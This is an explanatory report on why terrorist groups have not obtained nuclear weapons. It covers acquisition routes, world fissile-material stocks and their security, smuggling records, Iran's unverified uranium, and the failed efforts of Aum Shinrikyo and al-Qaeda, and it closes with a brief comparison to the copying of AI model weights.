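# Why nuclear weapons have not spread to terrorist groups, and what that implies for AI

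## The routes to a terrorist bomb and the barriers on each

Nine states have nuclear weapons. No non-state actor (a group or person acting without a state's authority) is publicly known to have built, bought or stolen one since the United States exploded the first in 1945. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), a review for Congress, reports no known case of terrorists acquiring one in the fifteen years since an earlier commission warned of the danger. Lack of interest alone cannot explain this, because a few groups, including the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, sought a bomb.

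*Meeting the Challenge*, the closing chapter of *The Four Faces of Nuclear Terrorism* by Charles Ferguson, William Potter and colleagues, lists four kinds of nuclear terrorism: detonating a stolen weapon, building a crude one from stolen or purchased material, attacking a nuclear installation, and scattering radioactive material with ordinary explosives, known as a "dirty bomb". A dirty bomb produces no nuclear explosion, and its ingredients are found in many thousands of hospitals and industrial sites around the world. In most cases it would kill nobody, according to the Harvard nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn, but it could empty several city blocks and cost many billions of dollars in disruption and cleanup.

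These lesser attacks have come much closer to happening. In 1995 the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where his people had buried a package of explosives and radioactive caesium in a Moscow park, and the authorities found it. In 2014 a saboteur, still unidentified, forced the automatic shutdown of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. Neither episode is much evidence about nuclear weapons, because they need a different kind of material.

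### The material, and who watches it

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are versions of an element with different atomic weights. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers want. An enrichment plant can raise that share, and uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and another plant has to separate it from the used fuel. In discussions of weapons, "fissile material" means material that can sustain a nuclear explosion, which in practice is HEU or separated plutonium.

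The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts this material in "significant quantities". Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines one as the approximate amount from which the making of a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU or 8 kg of plutonium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the unit exists to set how often inspectors must visit, and that it is a mistake to read it, as many writers do, as the least a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, so a theft below one significant quantity is not necessarily harmless. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, its inspectors would need to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

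Nuclear material is protected in two ways that are easily confused. *Safeguards* are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear security* is the guarding of material and sites against thieves and saboteurs, which is each state's own responsibility. An inspector who accounts for every kilogram has learnt that the government kept its promise not to divert material, but not whether the site's security would stop a raid.

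### Four routes

*Nuclear Terrorism*, a study by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research organisation, sets out the ways a terrorist group might get a nuclear bomb. The study predates Osama bin Laden's death, and its judgements about particular groups are out of date, but its account of the routes still holds.

**Making the material.** A group could try to produce its own HEU or plutonium and then build a weapon. It would face the highest barrier at the start, because production takes an industrial plant, a large specialised workforce and years of funding. CSBA rates this the least likely route, noting that the governments of Iraq and Libya failed at production even with oil revenue and territory of their own.

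**A group could steal or buy nuclear material and build the bomb itself.** This would spare it the hardest step, producing the material. It would still have to get enough, either by defeating the guards and material accounting at a site or by finding a seller who really has the material. CSBA reports that analysts have come to regard this route as the most plausible, because stocks are held at many military and civilian facilities, some of them poorly protected. To build the bomb, the group would have to choose between a simpler design that needs a great deal of material and one that needs less but is extremely difficult to make.

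How hard it would be for terrorists to build a bomb is still one of the main disputes in the field. The National Academies committee considers construction clearly less of an obstacle than the shortage of material. It cites a 1977 judgement by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that a small group could possibly design a crude device if someone supplied the materials. Being able to design a device does not mean being able to build one, and the committee expects an improvised device to be unreliable, with a low and unpredictable yield, and prone to going off by accident. Such a device could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people in a large city.

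**Stealing a finished weapon.** The barriers are armed protection and then use controls, the codes and mechanisms that stop a weapon from working without authority. NTI's *Foreword* (2004) to *The Four Faces*, written by the founders of the US programme to secure Soviet weapons, ranks theft or purchase of an intact weapon as the most destructive possibility and the least likely. The book's list leaves out home production, so its ranking covers a different set of routes from CSBA's, which it appears to contradict. Use controls are a larger uncertainty. All US weapons have them, but outsiders know little about those on other countries' weapons. Thieves who could not fire a stolen weapon might still try to recover its fissile material, but they would then have to build a bomb themselves.

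**Receiving a bomb from a state.** This would be by far the easiest route for the group, but a government would have to agree to it. CSBA's analysts give three reasons why it would refuse: the weapon is enormously valuable, the victim might trace it back to the donor, and the group might use it on a different target, including the donor. Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five nuclear-weapon states that are parties also promise not to transfer such weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers terrorists as well as other governments. A state could also help in smaller ways, with material, components or instruction, even if it had no bombs itself. The National Academies committee thinks such help would make success substantially more likely.

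Every route except home production depends on something that a state owns. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) concludes in its summary that, because states control almost all the weapons, usable material and design expertise, a terrorist nuclear attack requires a state's complicity, a failure of its controls, or the collapse of the state itself.

### Five explanations for the same absence

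The most common explanation is *scarce material*. On this view, many people could work out the rest, and the world is safe to the extent that HEU and plutonium are rare and locked up.

Others think the barrier is *missing know-how*. A writer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* criticised the assumption that a group with material in hand is only a few steps from a weapon. People can record explicit knowledge in text, drawings or code and pass it to anyone who can read them. They gain tacit knowledge by practising and by working beside those who already have it. A learner driver who has memorised a manual's explanation of the clutch, for example, will still stall the car. On this account, much weapons work requires tacit knowledge. Soviet scientists had an American design from a spy and an active programme of their own, but they still had serious problems reproducing the design.

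A third possible explanation is *working institutions*: treaties, inspections, guards, border checks, police and intelligence work. The National Academies committee credits international programmes with having prevented a terrorist nuclear attack so far, especially the American effort, from the early 1990s, to help Russia secure its weapons and material. This explanation overlaps with the first more than its advocates tend to admit, since fissile material is scarce partly because it is hard to make and partly because governments guard what exists. Only the guarding can lapse if budgets are cut or relations between governments worsen.

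*States' fear of retaliation* is another barrier. In the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a leader would use terrorists as a go-between only if he expected to stay anonymous, because one who did not mind retaliation could strike directly. They consider anonymity unlikely because investigators traced 73% of past high-casualty terrorist attacks to the perpetrators, and 97% of moderate- and high-fatality attacks on the territory of the United States or a major ally. Their reasoning is strong, but the percentages come from conventional attacks and measure only how often the group was identified. To link the group to a sponsor, they rely on a separate argument that few states sponsor terrorism and most groups have only one or two state sponsors. Fear of retaliation also does much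 less to deter a thief or a corrupt guard than a government deciding whether to hand over a weapon.

Finally, terrorist groups may have *little demand* for nuclear weapons. Bremer Mærli (2002) argued in *Nuclear Terrorism* that such weapons could drive away a group's supporters, expose it to discovery and ruin its political hopes. These risks matter most to movements that claim to represent a people or a class, and less to groups that try to provoke retaliation in the hope of a wider war or an apocalypse. The National Academies committee names Islamic State and some American extremists among these groups.

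### Why the explanations are hard to separate

All five predict that no terrorist group would acquire a nuclear weapon, and none has. Without a successful case to compare with the failures, outsiders cannot tell whether a barrier stopped every group or no group ever reached it.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a group has to obtain material and then turn it into a weapon, and write the chance of success as

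P = a × b

where *a* is the chance of obtaining enough material and *b* the chance of building a working device once it has. Imagine one world in which material is easy and building is hard, with *a* at 50% and *b* at 1%. Imagine another with the figures swapped. Both give a determined group a chance of 1 in 200, and with only a handful of groups trying, both would very probably produce the empty record we have. (The numbers are invented, and only their pattern matters.) Now let a perfect teacher appear, so that anyone with material can build. In the first world the danger rises a hundredfold. In the second it doubles. The past looks the same in both, and the future depends heavily on which one we live in.

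Motive makes things worse, because it is not independent of the barriers. The Norwegian terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer described the difficulty in a panel discussion published by Sagan, Hegghammer and colleagues (2014). He and Andreas Daehli had searched for cases in which terrorists used insiders to attack nuclear facilities. They confirmed one serious case, at a South African plant under construction in 1982, and thought there might be a handful more, against over 100,000 terrorist incidents of all kinds. They found no detailed manuals for the tactic either. That looks like low demand. But Hegghammer's own suggestion was that terrorists may consider recruiting an insider so difficult that they never try, and if so, what looks like indifference is good security at work. CSBA's analysts actually recommend producing this effect: convince a group that it cannot get a weapon, and it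 will spend its resources elsewhere. (Hegghammer's data were patchy, as he said, and they concern insiders, which is narrower than interest in a bomb.)

Bunn told the same panel that the public record held about twenty confirmed seizures of stolen HEU or plutonium, none clearly connected to terrorists. Only a few of the thefts had been noticed before the material turned up, which he takes as a strong sign that others were never noticed. The lack of known acquisitions by terrorists is therefore good evidence that no group has used a bomb, but somewhat weaker evidence about how well nuclear material has been secured.

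The absence of a nuclear terrorist attack does not show why none has happened. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, summarising Lieber and Press, says the risks facing any perpetrator have deterred nuclear terrorism for more than six decades. The National Academies committee gives much of the credit to security programmes. Either explanation may be right, and evidence that could distinguish between them has to come from events short of an attack: thefts that police interrupted, groups that tried and failed, states that had the material and still struggled to build a bomb, and institutions that lapsed without a disaster following.

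### Why copying is the issue for AI

A trained AI model consists of *model weights*, a file of numbers that is enough to run the model on adequate hardware. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. *Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train or run models. A thief who steals a kilogram of HEU has only that kilogram, and the owner's inventory is a kilogram short. Weights can be copied without removing the original, and each further copy costs almost nothing. If terrorists have no bomb mainly because the material is scarce, nothing equivalent protects weights once they are out, though the scarcity of chips may offer similar protection. Retaliation, institutions and weak demand could in principle still act as barriers, because they do not depend on the technology being hard to copy. It is less clear that a lack of know-how would remain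 a barrier, because a capable model might itself supply some of the skill that groups have lacked.

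## What stockpile figures and smuggling records show about scarce material

Fissile material is very hard for a terrorist group to get, yet the world has a great deal of it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, publishes estimates of what each country holds. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, which IPFM published in June 2026, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Unirradiated uranium has not been through a reactor, which would have made it intensely radioactive and much harder to steal.

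Dividing the plutonium by the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg gives a sense of scale:

570,000 kg ÷ 8 kg ≈ 71,000 significant quantities

That is nearly six times the number of nuclear warheads in existence, which *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, puts at 12,187. The figure for HEU is a wide range, because the IAEA's 25 kg refers only to the uranium-235 in it, and that share can be anything from 20% to nearly 100%. The 1,240 tonnes therefore comes to somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 significant quantities. These are not counts of possible weapons, but they do show that a lot of material exists. A group seeking 8 kg of plutonium needs about one part in 71,000 of the world's stock, so if scarcity has stopped it, access to the material is scarce rather than the material itself.

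### Who holds it, and who checks

IPFM divides each country's plutonium into what is in weapons or available for them, and what the country produced for civilian use or has promised not to put into weapons. The main holdings, in tonnes, are these:

| Country | In weapons or available for them | Other separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 88 | 116.1 |
| United States | 38.4 | 49.4 |
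| France | about 6 | 99.5 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | 116.8 |
| China | about 3 | 0.04 (last declared for 2016) |
| India | less than 1 | about 10 |
| Japan | none | 44.4 |

About three-quarters of the world's separated plutonium is neither in weapons nor available to weapons programmes. By contrast, some 1,100 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) are in weapons or available to weapons programmes. Most of the rest is fuel for naval and research reactors or American material waiting to be diluted to a lower enrichment. States without nuclear weapons have only about 4 tonnes of HEU between them.

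International inspectors check little of this material. IPFM counts about 0.6% of the world's HEU as safeguarded. This consists of 4 tonnes in states without nuclear weapons and 3.8 tonnes that France has declared civilian, which Euratom, the European Union's inspectorate, checks. IPFM also counts 165 tonnes of plutonium as safeguarded, or 29% of the world's total. That includes 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has the right to monitor under a 1997 agreement, though IPFM thinks it unlikely that American inspectors still go. Without those 15 tonnes, inspectors check less than a tenth of the world's HEU and plutonium combined.

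The nuclear-armed states own and guard the other nine-tenths, and for most of it they have made no promise that safeguards could check. A warhead store that no foreign inspector has entered may be among the best-protected buildings in its country. Outsiders still depend on the owner to notice and admit that something is missing. Guards can count warheads, but a plant that processes nuclear material in bulk has to measure it, and measurement errors can hide a loss. If plutonium accounts worldwide were wrong by a tenth of one per cent (a rate invented for illustration), the discrepancy would be 570 kg, about 71 significant quantities. Such errors may help explain why, by Bunn's account, owners missed most of the known thefts.

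The totals are estimates, and they are becoming harder for outsiders to make. China has not reported its civilian plutonium to the IAEA for any year after 2016. Kristensen and Korda say nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals. The last treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on deployed weapons expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

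The stock is also unlikely to shrink much soon. In the 1990s the United States and Russia committed to permanently removing some of their weapons material from military use, and they did eliminate part of it. Russia suspended its side of the main plutonium agreement in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025. In May 2025 the American government ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry instead. France intends to reuse material from weapons it dismantled in the 1990s in new ones as needed. India and Pakistan are still producing material for military purposes, and experts believe that Israel is too.

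### Fewer countries, but not much less material

Tonnage is a poor guide to the risk of theft. A thief needs only one badly guarded store, and adding a tonne to a vault that already holds a hundred makes little difference. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that campaigns for tighter nuclear security, therefore counts the countries that hold at least 1 kg of HEU or separated plutonium. That threshold is far below a significant quantity.

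When NTI published its first index of nuclear security in January 2012, 32 countries were above the threshold, according to Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012). Two years later there were 25. Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam had got rid of all or almost all of their stocks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* (2014). The decline then slowed. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*, a trade newsletter, reported that only Uzbekistan had left the list between the 2014 and 2016 editions. Two more countries had dropped off by 2023, bringing the total to 22, where it remained in 2026.

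These removals are probably the field's most solid achievement. A country with no HEU or plutonium has none for a corrupt guard to sell, even if its government falls or its security budget disappears. Better physical security can't give the same assurance. But the countries that gave up their material were not, on the whole, the ones that worried people most. In 2012 NTI rated Australia, Hungary and the Czech Republic the most secure of the 32 countries on its list, and two of those three were off the list by 2014. It rated North Korea, Pakistan and Iran the least secure, and all three still have material.

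The number of countries holding this material can also fall while stocks grow in those that remain. In its 2023 edition, NTI found that eight of the 22 had increased their stocks over the previous three years: France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. In the newest edition, published in September, NTI (2026) reports that the world total of HEU is slowly falling while separated plutonium accumulates, mostly in countries that run reprocessing plants, which extract it from used reactor fuel. Russia and the United States together hold 79% of the two materials combined.

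### Falling scores for nuclear security

The NTI index also gives each of the 22 countries a score out of 100. According to NTI, researchers use public information to assess five things: how much material a country has and at how many sites, its rules for protecting and accounting for it, the international commitments it has joined, how well its laws and regulators carry out those commitments, and surrounding risks such as corruption and armed conflict. When NTI changes the questions, it rescores earlier editions so that scores can be compared fairly over time.

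The scores rose for some years, but NTI (2020) reported that fewer countries were improving and that the average improvement had shrunk. In 2023 the median score of the countries with material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points. The largest holders' scores fell much more in the 2026 edition. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026), the United States dropped from 76 to 66, the biggest fall NTI has recorded for any country between editions, and Russia lost 7 points to reach 47. North Korea came last with 25, and Iran was next to last with 31.

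The falls do not directly show that theft has become easier. In *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (2025), Scott Roecker, who runs NTI's work on nuclear materials, attributed the 2023 decline to growing quantities of separated plutonium, a sharp reduction in what governments disclose to reassure each other, and more violence and instability. None of these causes means that guards had become worse at their jobs. While these dangers grew, Roecker reported, protection against insiders and staff attitudes to security had stagnated.

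Much the same applies to the American result of 2026, which NTI blames chiefly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's loss of independence from the White House. The commission oversees civilian nuclear sites, not warheads, and a regulator can lose its independence years before practices at a plant change, if they ever do. For Russia, the largest factors were the suspension of international cooperation and the production of new material, about 4,000 kg since 2023 according to the index figure SBS cited.

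An index built from public documents measures what a government requires better than it measures security in practice. A secretive country will lose points even if its guards are excellent, while one with model regulations that nobody follows may score well. The size of a country's nuclear industry also affects its score. In 2012 the United States tied with Belgium for 13th place, but it would have ranked second if not for its number of sites. No one has shown that a ten-point difference corresponds to any particular difference in the chance of a theft, and this would be hard to show because thefts of weapons-usable material are so rare.

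*5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (NTI, 2026) states that insiders (employees, contractors or guards with legitimate access) played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. Requiring staff to report suspicious behaviour is an inexpensive precaution against insiders, but only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require it at those facilities. Twelve require a yearly check of the site's computer security.

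### What smugglers have been caught with

The main record of attempts to steal and sell material is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which the agency set up in 1995. Governments use it to tell each other about nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. It lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only 14% involved nuclear material, a category that includes natural uranium and thorium. Most of the others involved radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, or contaminated objects such as scrap metal.

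The IAEA judges that 359 of the incidents in its database, nearly 8%, were probably or certainly connected with trafficking or malicious use, and that another 3,147 were probably or certainly not, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The agency cannot tell for the remaining quarter or so. Many thefts have ordinary explanations. A thief may take a device for its apparent resale or scrap value without knowing that it contains a radioactive source. States confirmed a link to trafficking in nearly 4% of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database.

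Few trafficking cases involve material that could go into a weapon. The fullest description of them is in an older IAEA release, *Nuclear Trafficking Latest Statistics Released*, which covers 1993 to 2004. Governments confirmed eighteen incidents of trafficking in HEU or plutonium in those twelve years. A few involved kilograms, but most involved very small amounts. In the last incident, in June 2003, police arrested someone trying to take 170 grams of HEU across a border. Even if it had been pure uranium-235, a buyer would have needed about 150 such consignments to make up one significant quantity.

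Physics Today reports that most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material have been of grams, and that the most recent involving kilograms was in 1994. The IAEA listed eighteen seizures, and a decade later Bunn counted about twenty. This suggests that such seizures became much less frequent after the 1990s, although the two counts may use different criteria. Where investigators established a motive, it was usually money. The IAEA regards most traffickers as opportunists with little planning, few resources and limited technical skill, though it has seen a few better-organised cases in the past decade, some involving people with a history of dealing in such material.

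The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research institute in California, compiles its own list of incidents, which shows a similar pattern for 2019. NTI's *2019 Archive of the CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* lists six incidents with nuclear material that year, none of them involving a quantity or type that could be used in a nuclear weapon. The list is a useful check on whether governments are hiding publicly known cases from the IAEA, but it doesn't cover cases that nobody discovered.

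### What the database misses

Reporting is voluntary, and in any one year most governments report nothing. In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states submitted incidents. Some of the others presumably had none to report, but there is no way to tell which. Membership has also grown, from 120 states at the end of 2012 (IAEA, 2013) to 138 at the end of 2018 (IAEA, 2019). The agency has widened its definition of an incident too, which at first covered only illicit trafficking.

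Trends in the totals are therefore almost meaningless. The IAEA attributes the 60% increase from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025 to states reporting old cases late. The number classed as trafficking or malicious use is steadier and much smaller. BusinessLive's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) reports six such cases among 168 incidents in 2023.

Fraud, on the other hand, makes the trade look larger than it is. The IAEA now includes scams, in which the goods on offer may not be radioactive at all, and even real uranium can be useless to a bomb-maker. In October 2026 the Georgian security service arrested a man who had allegedly asked a foreigner for $700,000 for uranium-238, the common isotope, which Geo News (2026) noted cannot be used to build a nuclear bomb. In several of the early HEU and plutonium cases, the sellers claimed that the small quantity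 seized was a sample from a larger stock. A swindler would say that as readily as a real thief, but if the claim was ever true, the larger stock may still exist.

The most serious gap in a database of this kind is that it misses successful sales. It consists largely of failed attempts, because police report the smugglers they arrest and owners report the thefts they notice. The IAEA acknowledges that it does not know how many sales have gone undetected.

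How much can one then infer from more than thirty years without a kilogram seizure? Suppose that police catch one in five deals of that size and that their governments always tell the IAEA. If there had been twenty such deals since 1994, the chance that all of them escaped would be

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%

If there had been only one deal, the chance that it escaped detection would be 80%. The detection rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that every deal runs the same independent risk. In practice, a skilled gang or a bribed border post could get many consignments through. With those reservations, the record is decent evidence against a busy market in bomb quantities of HEU or plutonium, but very weak evidence against a single successful sale, which is all a terrorist group would need if the sale were big enough.

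The barrier is not absolute, since on a few occasions in the 1990s thieves took kilograms of weapons-usable material from where it was kept. The end of these cases after 1994 is equally consistent with better security in the former Soviet Union and with thieves learning that real customers were hard to find. In either case, would-be buyers have faced three decades of a market full of gram quantities, worthless material and fraud, in which some of the other bidders were likely to be police.

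### Iran's unverified uranium

The largest current gap in international accounting arose when Iran shut IAEA inspectors out of its nuclear sites after the United States and Israel bombed them in June 2025. Before the bombing, inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily. A second war began in late February 2026, and although the heaviest fighting wound down in April, inspectors did not regain access to the bombed sites.

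The IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of HEU or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to a confidential report it circulated to governments on 13 November 2026. Bloomberg saw the report, and The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes it. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of material from peaceful use.

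If the whole of the HEU is at 60% uranium-235, the level usually given for this stock, then it amounts to

440.9 kg × 0.6 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Even at 20% it would still be 3.5. Set against the world's 1,240 tonnes, Iran's stock is less than one part in 2,500.

Grossi's sentence describes only what inspectors can establish, and "diversion" refers to something a government does, not a thief. The IAEA keeps track of material between visits with seals, cameras and records. Once that monitoring is interrupted, the agency cannot confirm what a store contains until inspectors go back and measure it. The uranium may be where it was before the strikes, perhaps under rubble, or the Iranian government may have moved it. The IAEA would have written the same report in either case. The account of that report mentions no theft, and Iran's government, which has good reason to guard its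 most valuable bargaining asset, may know where the material is.

More than 99% of the world's HEU is outside international inspection, yet hardly anyone concludes from this that thieves have it. Iran's case is different because its government promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections to show it was keeping that promise, and because inspectors once had reliable figures and no longer do.

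War can still indirectly raise the risk of theft. It can kill or scatter the people who look after a store, and a government hiding uranium from foreign bombers may move it to places never designed to hold it. NTI already ranked Iran 21st of 22 countries for security. If inspectors eventually return and find less than the 440.9 kg in the last trustworthy inventory, they may have been without access for too long to tell whether the missing uranium was destroyed in the bombing, kept back by the government or stolen by an insider.

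## Groups that tried: Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Smuggling records show a market with plenty of sellers and hardly any real customers, but al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo were among them. Both had money, educated members and years without serious government interference, yet there is no public evidence that either obtained any highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The fullest comparison of the two is RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), which Sara Daly, John Parachini and William Rosenau wrote for the US Air Force. Islamic State later governed a large city with university laboratories but, as far as outsiders know, never made a serious attempt at a nuclear weapon.

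### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, taught that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would set off Armageddon and that only his followers would survive it. He sought power peacefully at first, but after the sect did badly in Japan's 1990 general election, he began to argue for using violence to bring about the catastrophe.

Aum recruited more than 300 scientists by promising them laboratories, money and the freedom to do original research. Their degrees were in medicine, biochemistry, biology and genetic engineering, and according to RAND none of them was clearly a nuclear physicist. Many had gone to Japan's best universities but had not become leaders in their fields. J. Carson Mark, a former American weapons designer, thought that even a minimal bomb-building team would need specialists from several branches of physics and engineering, fields in which Aum was short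 of people.

The sect first tried to buy a weapon in Russia, where it may have had up to 35,000 followers. Asahara led a delegation there in 1992 and met the vice-president and the speaker of parliament. Oleg Lobov, the head of Russia's Security Council, reportedly received between $500,000 and $1 million from Aum, and American congressional investigators concluded that the sect had recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists. The nuclear energy minister refused to meet the sect. Kiyohide Hayakawa, a senior member who made eight trips to Russia in 1994, wrote "Nuclear warhead. How much?" in a notebook, along with a price of $15 million.

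That notebook is the best-known evidence of Aum's nuclear ambitions, but it is ambiguous. A US senator involved in hearings on the sect in 1995 said it was unclear whether the entries recorded real negotiations. William Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, writes only that Aum "contemplated" acquiring nuclear weapons.

What the sect did in Australia went further than contemplation. In 1993 it bought a remote sheep farm, took out mineral exploration licences through two front companies and flew in 25 people with mining equipment. They found little uranium. Members also asked a geologist about shipping ore to Japan, but the Australian authorities refused to let key people back into the country, and Aum gave up. A rich deposit would not have helped much. Since only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the 25 kg in one significant quantity is spread through at least

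25 kg ÷ 0.007 ≈ 3,600 kg of natural uranium

and somebody would still have had to enrich it. This was the route that defeated the governments of Iraq and Libya.

Asahara had predicted that Armageddon would begin in 1995, and his standing as a prophet depended on something dramatic happening by then. Aum's chemical programme was much further along than its nuclear one, so its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway that year. The Japanese and Russian governments then broke up most of the organisation.

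Aum also failed to make biological weapons, even though it had recruited graduates in the right subjects for that work, so a lack of the right degrees is unlikely to fully explain its nuclear failure. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary who led a study of the sect, argued that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) also blame the leadership, saying that unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious decisions from the top hampered both the nuclear and the chemical work.

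The first obstacle to Aum's nuclear effort was a lack of nuclear material, because nobody sold it any. It is less clear why. RAND concludes that Russian officials were less corrupt, and Russian nuclear sites more secure, than many Western analysts had claimed. It also suggests that officials may have suspected Aum of working for a foreign intelligence service, or that the sect's contacts were good but not good enough. The public evidence contains no documented offer to anyone who could have removed a weapon or material from a store. Lobov reportedly took money for a university, but that does not show what he would have done if asked for a warhead. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that Russian guards were honest.

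Most of what outsiders know about Aum comes from the investigations that followed the subway attack. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) later drew on interviews with key insiders, some of whom were awaiting execution, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Those interviews mainly concern chemical and biological weapons. RAND calls the information about Aum's activities in Russia incomplete. In 2000 Japanese police found that members had broken into computer networks to collect data on nuclear facilities in several countries and had compiled files on 75 researchers. Nobody has fully explained this, though the group's spokesman said it wanted to be ready for accidents at power stations.

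### Al-Qaeda

In an interview published in January 1999, Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons for the defence of Muslims "a religious duty". In November 2001 he claimed to have nuclear and chemical weapons already, as a deterrent. After the attacks of September 2001, Mowatt-Larssen led the American government's effort to find out what weapons al-Qaeda had. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), he argues that the group's leaders wanted a mushroom cloud over an American city rather than a deterrent, and that this is why they kept looking for a true nuclear bomb when a dirty bomb would have been far easier.

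Al-Qaeda's search for nuclear material began in Sudan, where bin Laden lived in the early 1990s. His agent for nuclear purchases was Mamdouh Mahmud Salim, who apparently had no scientific training. In late 1993 Salim agreed to buy enriched uranium but was offered low-grade reactor fuel instead. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector, told a New York court in 2001 that al-Qaeda had been willing to pay $1.5 million for uranium said to come from South Africa. He did not know whether the sale went through, though he had heard that tests showed the uranium to be genuine. Such a result would not have shown that it could be used in a bomb, because natural uranium and reactor fuel would also test as genuine uranium. Other sellers reportedly offered the group radioactive waste and "red mercury", a supposed weapons ingredient that swindlers had been selling for years.

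Sellers in the same market fared little better. In the 1970s two fuel rods disappeared from a research reactor in Kinshasa. One surfaced in Italy in 1998, when a gang linked to organised crime tried to sell it to undercover police posing as Middle Eastern buyers. The asking price fell from 40 billion lire to 22 billion, about $12.6 million, and courts later sentenced thirteen people. Each rod held about 280 grams of uranium at just under 20% uranium-235, so a buyer would have needed roughly 450 rods to match the uranium-235 in one significant quantity, at a total cost of more than $5 billion at the gang's price. RAND could not establish where the first rod had been for twenty years, or what became of the second.

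By 2001 al-Qaeda was in Afghanistan under the Taliban's protection, and it had found better advisers. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had spent 38 years in Pakistan's civilian nuclear programme, met bin Laden that summer. Mahmood later confessed to discussing how al-Qaeda might build a bomb. By his account, he told bin Laden that producing the material for one would be too hard for the group, and bin Laden asked what would happen if he already had it. Bin Laden claimed to have some radioactive material from an Uzbek militant group, but Mahmood reportedly told him it was no use for a nuclear weapon.

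Accounts differ on how much Mahmood gave away. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison repeated an American intelligence conclusion that Mahmood and a colleague had supplied a blueprint for a weapon. RAND thinks Mahmood may have shared classified information, and perhaps told al-Qaeda which technology and suppliers to look for, but probably lacked the specialised knowledge to build a bomb. It also notes that teams have built every successful nuclear weapon so far, while al-Qaeda seems to have met only a few experts, possibly only briefly.

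After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001, soldiers and journalists found thousands of al-Qaeda documents. The most discussed was an essay of about 25 handwritten pages called "Superbomb". David Albright, a physicist who examined it, thought parts of it were fairly sophisticated and others naive or plainly wrong, with many critical steps missing. He still thought al-Qaeda would probably have acquired nuclear weapons if it had remained powerful in Afghanistan for several more years. The searchers found no weapon, no fissile material and no evidence of where the group would have got any, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast. However, some papers had probably been removed or destroyed before the searchers arrived.

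Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, claimed that the group had bought portable Soviet bombs in Central Asia. Newspapers in several countries published similar stories, one of which involved more than twenty warheads. RAND found no firm evidence that any such sale was completed. The stories are even less believable now that a quarter of a century has passed without any such bomb exploding.

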